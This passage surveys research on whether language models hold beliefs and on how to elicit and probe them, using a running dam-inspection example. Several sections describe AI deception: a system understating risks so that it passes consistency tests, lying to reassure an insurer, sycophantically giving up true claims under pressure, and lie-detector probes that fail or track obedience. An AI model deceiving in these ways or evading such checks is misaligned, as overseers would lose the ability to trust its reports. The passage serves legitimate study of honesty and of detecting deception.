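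The first condition is accuracy, meaning the mark should tend to agree with the truth on subjects the system has learned about. Individual beliefs can be false, but there would be little reason to call a mark a belief if it had no connection with the truth on any subject. The second is coherence. A system that marks "the dam has a hidden crack" as true should not also mark "the dam has no hidden crack" as true. The third is uniformity, which requires the same kind of mark to work across subjects, rather than one for dams and an unrelated one for geography. The fourth is use, which requires the system to rely on the mark when it decides what to say. All four come in degrees. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these conditions to the internal activity of language models and reported strong accuracy and use in large models, moderate coherence, and uniformity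 when they trained their detectors on varied data.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form beliefs. A language model calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next, picks one and repeats. They compare this to a random walk through a network of words, in which the probability of each step comes from patterns in human writing. Nothing in the process is directed at truth, and true and false sentences are both just continuations with some probability. A larger model estimates the probabilities better but, in their view, still does the same kind of calculation. They say a model becomes "more convincing rather than more knowing" when it is connected to documents and databases.

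Herrmann and Levinstein had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They think it confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but people track the truth about many things because it helps them survive. Similarly, a model predicting the last page of a dam inspection report may do better if it works out from earlier readings whether the dam was cracked. Whether models do this is an empirical question that a description of their training cannot settle. Mendozza and Søgaard's results suggest that large models do distinguish internally between true and false claims.

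Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a model learns from text rather than from contact with the world. But an engineer who had only read about a dam could still have beliefs about it, so learning from text seems to affect how reliable a system's beliefs are more than whether it has any.

The company needs to know whether treating the system as having a credence about the dam helps predict what the system will say and do. Researchers can test that without settling this dispute.

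### Asking for a credence

The obvious method is to ask the system for a number between 0 and 1, after spelling out what counts as a crack. A person who has just said "70 percent" may try to stay consistent with it in later answers, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model starts each new conversation in the same state, without memory of the last. The company can therefore ask the same question a hundred times in different words, in separate conversations, without any answer influencing the next.

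An evaluator can also infer a system's credence from its choices. Suppose the evaluator offers the system a bet that gains four points if the dam is cracked and loses one point otherwise. If the system's credence that the dam is cracked is c, it should expect to gain 4c − (1 − c) = 5c − 1 points, which is more than zero when c is above 0.2. Accepting the bet therefore suggests a credence of at least 20 percent. Raising the gain to nine points lowers the threshold to 10 percent, so a series of bets can narrow down the credence.

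When economists ask people for probabilities, they often pay them in a way that makes it costly to give anything other than their real opinion. A common method uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the system has a credence of 0.7 that the dam is cracked and reports the number r, its expected loss is

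0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r².

If it reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.5 would give an expected loss of 0.25, and reporting 1 would give 0.30. For any report r, the expected loss is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so every report other than 0.7 has a higher expected loss. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the loss were the distance between the report and the outcome, the system's expected loss would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do better to exaggerate.

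Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on language models, which cannot receive payment and might not care about money if they could. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models that their answers would be scored by squared error. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the ordinary question, but those of Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, changed substantially more. A developer could instead use the score in training, so that the system adjusts towards reports that score better.

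Any such score needs an observable outcome. The company can score forecasts that a dam will leak within a year, and verdicts on dams that it later drills. But a crack in a dam that is never drilled remains a latent fact, so the company has no outcome to put into the formula. If it used the engineers' opinion instead, it would reward the system for predicting what the engineers think.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

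If a system has a credence about the dam, the same credence should show up in its answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using three tasks. In the first, a model read the profile of a patient from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in one condition than in the other.

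The researchers asked each model 16 separate questions about each of 500 cases per subject. In three, the model had to say how likely the claim was, once as a number, once as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing among ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, four told the model to act if the probability reached a certain threshold, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. Someone who wants the best expected result would make the same decision given a threshold of 20 percent, a bet that gains four points or loses one, or a statement that missing an illness is four times as bad as doing a needless test.

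Smolin and Wilder then assumed that the model had a single degree of belief about each case, a number z between 0 and 1, and that apart from chance nothing else about the case affected its answers. The probabilities it stated would scatter around z. The probability that it said yes to a decision would depend on z as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), where β is greater than 0.

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Each decision has its own α and β, which together determine how high z must be before the model is more likely to answer yes than no, and how sharply it switches from no to yes. The formula has to be this simple for the test to be very informative, because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any pattern of answers in a single number.

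They estimated the formulas from one set of cases and applied them to new ones. For each new case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions.

They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. Suppose the system recommends drilling at two of five dams. An observer had predicted the probability of that recommendation as 0.9 and 0.4 for those two dams, and as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other three. Pairing each of the two dams with each of the other three gives six pairs. In five of them, the observer gave the higher probability to the dam where the system recommended drilling, so the concordance is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

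For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three subjects, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate on kinds of decisions and subjects that the researchers had not used to estimate the formulas. This is harder to explain if the models had merely learned separate habits for separate questions.

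For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full set of answers, counting only concordance above the 0.5 that guessing achieves. For example, if the full set reached 0.90, a single stated probability that reached 0.87 would have 92.5 percent of its performance. This suggests that the dam company can get a fairly good measure of the opinion that a strong system's decisions reflect by asking the system directly.

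The stated probability was a worse guide to the weaker models. Their thresholds for acting also tended to change when the same decision was reworded, and they often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. Risk aversion might explain this higher bar, as it might in a person. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities, so "0.2" from such a model may not mean quite what it would from an engineer. The strongest model came closest to using the thresholds in its instructions.

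### Beliefs that differ between runs

So far we have treated the system as having a single opinion, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, and each copy writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Smolin and Wilder tested whether the copies agree. They took 30 cases from each subject, had each model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. This gave 750 answers per model and subject.

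About half of the variation in the answers about any one case came from differences in the passage the model had written first. In one run the model might reason its way to a high probability that a patient was ill, and in another to a low one, from the same profile. One run's answers still helped to predict another's, which suggests that copies of a model share some opinions. But predictions usually improved, sometimes substantially, when they used evidence from the same run.

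Asking what the dam system believes may therefore be misleading unless we specify the run. If ten runs give credences between 0.2 and 0.8 that the crack exists, the company should not take the first answer as the system's settled view. The researchers tested only two models this way, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Neither is among the strongest, and better models may vary less.

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They show that a belief-like number predicts behaviour, but someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or contact with the world, will say this is not enough. Their tests also used only one-off questions with two possible answers, a small part of what these systems do.

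A more practical problem is that the inferred number may not be the system's own opinion. Nobody in these experiments gave the models a reason to mislead, but a system that had decided to present a cracked dam as sound could answer all 16 questions as if its credence were 0.05, and the analysis would recover 0.05. A system that answered every question as it expected the engineers to would also appear to have a single coherent belief, but that belief would be the one it attributed to the engineers.

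### When choices contain more than the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues devised a test for part of this problem. If a system's stated probability fully summarizes what it has worked out about a dam, then someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the concrete from the system's decisions.

Suppose the system gives each of 100 dams a 0.3 probability of having a crack. In separate conversations about the same dams, it recommends drilling at 50 of them and not at the other 50. The company drills at all 100 and finds cracks in 24 of the first group and 6 of the second. The stated probability was right on average, since 30 of the 100 dams were cracked. But the system's recommendations separated dams with a 48 percent risk from dams with a 12 percent risk, even though it had given them all the same probability. Yamin and colleagues say that an agent in such a case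 must "know more than they say".

The test also requires stated probabilities to guide action. As the system's stated probability of a crack rises, it should shift towards decisions that make more sense if there is a crack. The test does not assume anything in particular about what the system wants, and it allows for some randomness in its choices.

The experiments used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The experiments tested GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, giving 16 combinations of model and task. In all 16, the model's decisions contained information about the patient that its stated probability left out, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the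 error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. In several combinations, adding it made no difference to the predictions or made them slightly worse.

The models did better on the second requirement. In nine combinations, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and the results in six more were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated it.

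A third test checked whether the models' stated probabilities fit together. If a system thinks there is an even chance that the builders poured the concrete in hot weather, its credence in the crack should be halfway between the credence it would have if they did and the credence it would have if they did not. If those are 0.4 and 0.2, it should be 0.3. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a standard statistical program did, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one. This is evidence that even models that meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use fairly well fall short on coherence, another of their four conditions.

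A system can fail the first test without hiding anything. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, and a model's opinion can vary between conversations. If the stated probability is a slightly noisy reading of the system's view, the decision provides a second reading, which adds information just as a second blood pressure measurement does. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using the belief they had inferred from all 16 answers, and the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the outcome beyond that belief. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it, because they did not run the test on the stated probability alone for comparison, and the inferred belief already took account of the decision being tested.

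Passing also doesn't show that the system is honest. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass, and a simple one might too. Suppose the system always stated half its real credence, giving 0.4 when it thought 0.8. Its decisions would add no information to the stated number, because anyone could double that number to recover the real credence. The decisions would also still shift in the right direction as the number rose. The system would therefore pass both tests while understating every risk. If the company had drilled enough dams, it could catch this by checking how often it found cracks when the system said 0.4.

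### Telling a lie from a mistake

Ren and colleagues published the MASK benchmark in 2025 to separate honesty from accuracy, which requires finding out what a model believes. Smolin and Wilder cite MASK as an evaluation that makes sense only if models have beliefs that a tester can elicit, and they think their own results support that assumption.

A test of this kind compares what the system says in two situations. Suppose it says the dam is almost certainly cracked when nothing seems to depend on its answer, but says the dam is sound when the company asks it to help reassure an insurer. The second statement contradicts what the system appears to believe, which is evidence of a lie. If it had said the dam was sound both times and drilling then showed a crack, it would have made an honest mistake. An ordinary accuracy test would mark the statement to the insurer wrong in both cases.

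A tester can compare the two conversations without knowing whether the dam is cracked, so the method can find evidence of dishonesty even about latent facts, where testers can't get evidence of inaccuracy. But it assumes that the neutral answer is sincere, so a system that lied in both conversations would look honest but mistaken. Separate runs of a model can also form different opinions, and a sincere difference between runs could look like a lie. A tester should therefore repeat the neutral question several times and look for lies only where the answers are steady.

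Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an AI lie without mentioning belief. They define it as a false statement that the system has selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure on it to be true. A tester could look for this by varying the circumstances. If the system called dams sound whenever their owners were paying customers, and changing the sensor readings made hardly any difference, its false statements would be lies in this sense even if it had no beliefs. The definition is useful for judging conduct, but the company cannot use it to find out what the system has worked out about the company's dam.

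### Claims that models abandon under pressure

A system that gives up a claim whenever someone argues with it may not seem to have believed the claim. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 would hold on to five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. In the conversations they report, a user applied up to 20 kinds of pressure, none of which included specific evidence against the proposition. Some appealed to friendship and trust, and others argued that a model has only statistical patterns from its training and so cannot really know anything.

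Every model eventually gave in. The earlier ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and some agreed that Barcelona was the capital after the user persuaded them that friends should trust each other. The newer models often resisted personal appeals, pointed out the manipulation and refused to go on. But they remained vulnerable to philosophical arguments about their own knowledge. They would admit that their confidence was only a product of training, then treat this as a reason to doubt a claim about arithmetic. When they gave in, none of them said that they could not answer the argument but still thought that 2 + 2 = 4.

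This is weaker evidence against machine belief than it may appear. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement, and their summary of the results counted a turn if this happened in at least one of five runs. Some models returned to the truth later in the same conversation. The study did not test people in the same conversations, so nobody knows how many of them would also give way. And a model that says "the Earth is flat" to agree with an insistent user may not have changed its internal opinion, which Sokol and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure.

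The results suggest that a manager at the dam company who dislikes the system's verdict could argue with it until it answered that the dam was sound. That answer would reflect the conversation more than the sensor readings. The company should ask the question in a fresh conversation, without revealing which answer it wants, and record the answer before anyone argues with the system.

### Stated reasons and written reasoning

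A system may report its opinion accurately but be wrong about how it formed that opinion. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. A drug, for example, might be high in efficacy but low in safety. They estimated from several thousand choices how much weight a model gave each attribute, then used the weights to predict its choices in new cases.

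The predictions were right 80.4 percent of the time, so the models were not choosing arbitrarily. But the attribute a model named as most important had the most influence in the researchers' analysis only 61.0 percent of the time. Naming one of the four at random would match 25 percent of the time. Some mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had similar influence. The mismatch rate was 11 percent in the quarter of cases where the top attribute led by the most, and 42 percent in the quarter where the top two were closest.

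To find out which account was better, Freedman and Toni removed information from the question in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute that their analysis had picked out changed the model's choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute that the model had named. When a model's explanation conflicted with its pattern of choices, the pattern was usually the better guide to what would change its choice.

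Many models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but this text may be an incomplete record of what they think. Smolin and Wilder found that the passage a model happened to write accounted for about half of the variation in its later answers about a case. Such a passage can still leave out other things that influenced the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and might reject one because of her race but justify the decision on other grounds. They cite work by Zhou and Joachims showing how easy it is to produce a plausible justification that does not match how a model works.

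Freedman and Toni tested four families of model with and without extra reasoning. With it, the stated reason matched the inferred one more often in all three subjects for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. For GPT-5-nano on software, the rate rose from 37 to 55 percent. For Ministral-3-14B, the rate fell in all three subjects, although that test compared two separately trained versions of the model. Extra reasoning seems to improve self-reports in some models, but even in the best result, GPT-5-mini on policy, only 85 percent of explanations matched the choices. These are all fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

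The company can still use what the system writes if it treats the text as a claim to test. If the system writes that the dam must be sound because the concrete is young, the engineers can change only the concrete's age in the data and ask again in a new conversation. If the verdict stays the same over many runs, it probably didn't depend on the concrete's age. They could then change the echo readings, the reservoir level and the name of the dam's owner, one at a time. If only the owner's name changed the verdict, the engineers would have reason to distrust it, however sensible the written reasoning was.

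## Reading truth and falsehood from a model's internal activity

An AI system may have worked out that a dam is cracked even if it says in every answer that the dam is structurally sound. Its owners can look for traces of that conclusion because they can read every number the computer calculates while the model runs.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which several of the experiments below use, each list has 8,192 numbers. The layers add information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for the last word of "The dam has a hidden crack" can carry information about the whole sentence. A single number in the list usually means little by itself, so researchers look for a weighted sum of all the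 numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones.

### How to build a probe

A probe is a small classifier that computes such a sum. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that people already know to be true or false, such as "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru".

2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle of the stack, and at a chosen token, often the last.

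3. Fit a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the statement is true.

4. Test the classifier on new topics, such as chemical elements. A probe that works only on cities may have learned something about cities.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

P(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the threshold, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible.

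The mass-mean probe is simpler. Its weights are the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false).

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Three true statements give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), which average (4, 2). Three false ones give (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3), which average (1, 3). The mass-mean direction is the first average minus the second, or (3, −1), so a statement's score is three times its first activation minus its second. The true statements score 8, 9 and 13, and the false ones 1, 2 and −3. The point halfway between the two averages scores 5, which can serve as the threshold. If "The dam has a hidden crack" gives (3, 2), it scores 7, so the probe classes it as true.

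A logistic probe with the same weights and b = −5 would give this statement a score of σ(2), or about 0.88. This is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement's activations belong to the true group, which may differ from the model's own confidence that the statement is true.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC. This is the same measure as the concordance in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, applied here to pairs of one true and one false statement. Random guessing also scores 0.5 here, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

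### A search without labels

Someone has to label the training statements, and nobody can label a claim that nobody can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It presents every claim in two versions, one that affirms it and one that denies it, and first adjusts the activations so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "no". The probe then gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises this loss:

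(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy the first term by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method was important because it showed that a truth-like direction can be found without human labels. But many properties other than truth switch between a claim and its denial. If the engineers think that the dam is cracked, "the engineers would agree with this" holds for the claim and fails for the denial, so a probe for the engineers' opinion could reach a loss of zero, as could a probe for what the company wants to hear. Even tossing a coin for each dam to decide which version gets 1 and which gets 0 would give a loss of zero. Which consistent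 property the search finds depends on how the model arranges its activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect it to be truth. A perfectly consistent probe also has the same loss as its reverse, so someone has to know the answer to at least one question to tell whether a high output means "true" or "false".

### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

It isn't obvious why a model that learns to predict text should mark statements as true or false at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it helps because falsehoods tend to occur together. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance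 would predict. (An article can mention an event in order to deny it, so this is only indirect evidence about false statements.)

They tested the idea in a very small model. Each of its training texts consisted of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that checks the first pair against its memory therefore knows whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are very many possible attributes, this saves it on average

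−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of prediction error per text. The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Models learned the distinction even at 99 percent. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones after about 7,500.

The model combines the attribute it predicted with the one that appears in the text, giving them opposite signs. If they match, they largely cancel and leave small activations, while a mismatch leaves large ones. The model then rescales every activation vector to the same length, which turns this difference in size into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair.

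Larger models behave in some of the ways this account predicts. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower when a factual sentence followed false sentences than when it followed true ones. Adding three times the mass-mean direction to the model's activations raised the lowered probability.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, and in their small model "truth" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. A direction that arises this way may track agreement with the most common claims in the training text. No text in the dam system's training mentions the hidden crack, so this account gives little assurance that the direction would provide useful information about it.

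### Changes of wording and context

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements well, but Herrmann and Levinstein found an early failure. Probes of this kind broke down on negated statements such as "Madrid is not in Peru". In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation based on two directions in the activations. One is high for all true statements, while the other is high for true plain statements but low for true negated ones. Both directions separate true from false plain statements, so a probe trained only on those may rely on either. If it relies on the second, it can misclassify negated statements even though the first still separates true from false.

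*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models themselves lose the distinction by training a new probe on every altered version of its statements. The alterations included negation, typos, stray punctuation, the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translation into French and Spanish. Negation no longer lowered the scores of the probe examined most closely, which supports Bürger's explanation, but the other changes did. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, and the scores fell as the model assigned the wording a lower probability. This pattern recurred across ten models, four datasets and more than 2,000 probes. The scores fell about as fast on questions that the model could answer correctly as on the full set.

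Some of this decline may mean little, since enough typos can make a statement hard for anyone to identify. The translations are more troubling because they weakened the probes even though the translated text was no harder for the model to predict. Errors in the machine translation may explain only part of this effect. An inspection report full of sensor codes and abbreviations is also unlike most of a language model's training text, so the company could not assume that a probe with excellent scores on simple sentences would work on the report.

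Context can also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations when it was about to complete a statement truly and when it was about to complete it falsely. They did this with and without an accompanying passage, then calculated the angle between the two resulting directions. In the two-number example above, a passage that changed the truth direction from (3, −1) to (2, 1) would have turned it by 45 degrees. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the two directions were roughly at right angles in the early layers and closer together in the middle ones, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned turned the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

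Context usually also widened the gap between true and false, so a probe fitted with the passage present might work well. Adarsh and colleagues measured angles, not how often an existing probe fails, so their result gives a reason to test probes in context but not an error rate. The dam company would also care about the case they found most disruptive, in which the sensor data contradict what the system learned about dams of that type.

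### Different kinds of lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

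One kind was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted this as a lie. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expected falsehoods, they counted *true* statements as lies.

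A probe trained on all these kinds together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues use this result to reconcile the earlier findings, proposing that a model contains many truth directions, some that work for every subject, some for a few, and some for only one. A probe trained on geography may combine a general direction with one specific to geography, and the specific one can make the probe fail on other subjects. On this account, a probe could fail on other subjects even if the model has a general direction, and could succeed even if the model also has specialised ones.

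To find directions of both sorts, they trained a probe on all subjects, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. They then trained probes on single subjects using what remained. These probes were accurate on their own subject and close to guessing on the others. The similarity between two probes also predicted how well one would do on the other's data. A measure of similarity that discounted directions along which activations hardly vary accounted for 98 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 56 percent for an ordinary measure of the angle between the probes.

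The hypothesis explains the conflicting results well, but the "general" direction may not be a direction for truth. To do well on the dishonest-person statements, a probe has to score false statements as honest and true ones as lies. The probe trained on everything did this, so it cannot simply be tracking whether statements are true. It may track whether a statement is what would be expected in the conversation, which is of limited use to engineers who want facts about concrete.

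There is also some doubt about whether models use the general direction. When the researchers pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along most of the specialised directions, the model favoured correct answers slightly more. Pushing along the general direction made it favour them less. Such a direction could still help someone monitor a model, but it fits poorly with the view that a belief must guide what a system says.

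In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report less encouraging results for training on mixed data. They trained probes on examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on other kinds of lies. On Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), a logistic probe scored 0.84 when the model had instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human, but 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

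A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. Reversing the probe would have given 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of that kind of lie. The model's activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies. When the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations, it scored 0.95 on the other half. More complex classifiers did not consistently improve the results, and training on the full mixture of lies was never the best option.

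This does not necessarily conflict with the success of joint training on Llama. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples of the kinds of lie it was trained on, whereas Moustafa and colleagues tested theirs on kinds it had never seen. As Ying and colleagues warn, broad training may recover a direction that covers every known kind of lie and still fail on a new kind.

One possible remedy is to train probes on only a small part of the activations. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models answer questions as honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor. They trained probes on only the three directions along which the characters' activations differed most. These probes usually did better on unfamiliar datasets than probes trained on all the activations, though sometimes worse on familiar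 ones. The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### Probes that detect obedience

Models can also play characters who believe false things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They tested whether a probe would classify the characters' statements as false because they contradicted the model's default beliefs, or as true because the characters believed them.

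In the first test, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same character instruction, a probe that asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads its activations as it replies fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Another fell from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others barely changed.

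A further test helps to explain these failures. The model received a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the false answer followed the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, most of them below 0.2. The exception scored 0.96, but it had scored only 0.20 on the characters' original answers, so its output seems to have been reversed. These probes had apparently learned to treat following instructions as a sign of truth. If the dam company told its system to write a report calling the dam sound, a probe like this might class the report as true because the system had followed its instructions.

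von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts together with examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the character instruction, and stayed at or above 0.90 on all three models. It also got a perfect score on the brackets test, though that is less impressive because they had designed its training to remove the link between truth and obedience. Nobody knows how many other misleading links remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for such links almost perfectly, but still scored 0.17 in the role-play with the shared instruction.

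### What a probe may be tracking

These experiments suggest that a so-called truth probe might track any of at least four things: what is true, what the model believes, what the model was told to say, or what people commonly say. All four usually agree on sentences like "Madrid is in Spain", so high scores on such sentences don't show which one the probe tracks. A tester needs false statements on which the four differ.

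| False statement | The probe will score it high if it tracks | The probe will score it low if it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| One that the model has instructions to make | the instruction | truth or the model's belief |
| A popular myth that the model rejects when asked plainly | what people commonly say | truth or the model's belief |
| A mistake that the model sincerely makes | the model's belief | truth |

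The brackets test is a version of the first row, and most earlier probes failed it. The role-play with a shared instruction also belongs in that row.

The evidence on popular myths is weaker. von Klinski and colleagues showed a model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded false answers, until it assigned a higher probability to a false answer than to a true one. This separates truth from what the model predicts will come next in a conversation, which is not quite the same as what people commonly say. One of the datasets Haller and colleagues used consists of questions about common misconceptions, and their probe did much better than chance on the original wording. But they had trained the probe on questions of the same type, so it may have learned to recognize misconceptions.

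The role-play experiments cannot separate truth from belief, because von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant. In the data that remained, truth and belief always agreed. The company could test for the difference using dams that it has already drilled and about which the system was consistently and confidently wrong. A probe that tracks belief should repeat the system's mistakes. If a probe matched the drilling results instead, the system's activations would contain information that its answers didn't use.

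For the undrilled dam, we can reasonably expect a probe to reveal at most the system's belief or the information behind it. If nothing in the sensor data distinguishes a cracked dam from a sound one, nothing in the activations can either.

### Putting activations into words

A probe tests for one thing, which its makers have to choose in advance. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious goal, "thought logging", in which a second system would use the details of an AI's workings, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to list as many of the AI's propositional attitudes as possible over time. A propositional attitude is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing that a dam is cracked or wanting the engineers to think it is sound. Extended versions would also record the AI's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism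 responsible for it.

The company could learn much more from a log like this than from a probe. "Credence 0.8 that the dam has a hidden crack" and "aims to make the engineers think that it has none" would be separate entries, so the company could tell a lie from a mistake. Nobody has such a log for people, and we mostly infer their attitudes from their behaviour. Chalmers thinks access to an AI's algorithm gives researchers a head start, but he calls the programme "highly nontrivial".

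In a step in this direction, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The training combined question-and-answer data, classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text around the activations. They demonstrated the method on a model trained to play Taboo by getting the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the secret word and the model's goal. More varied training improved the oracles, and they could often answer questions quite unlike those they had trained on.

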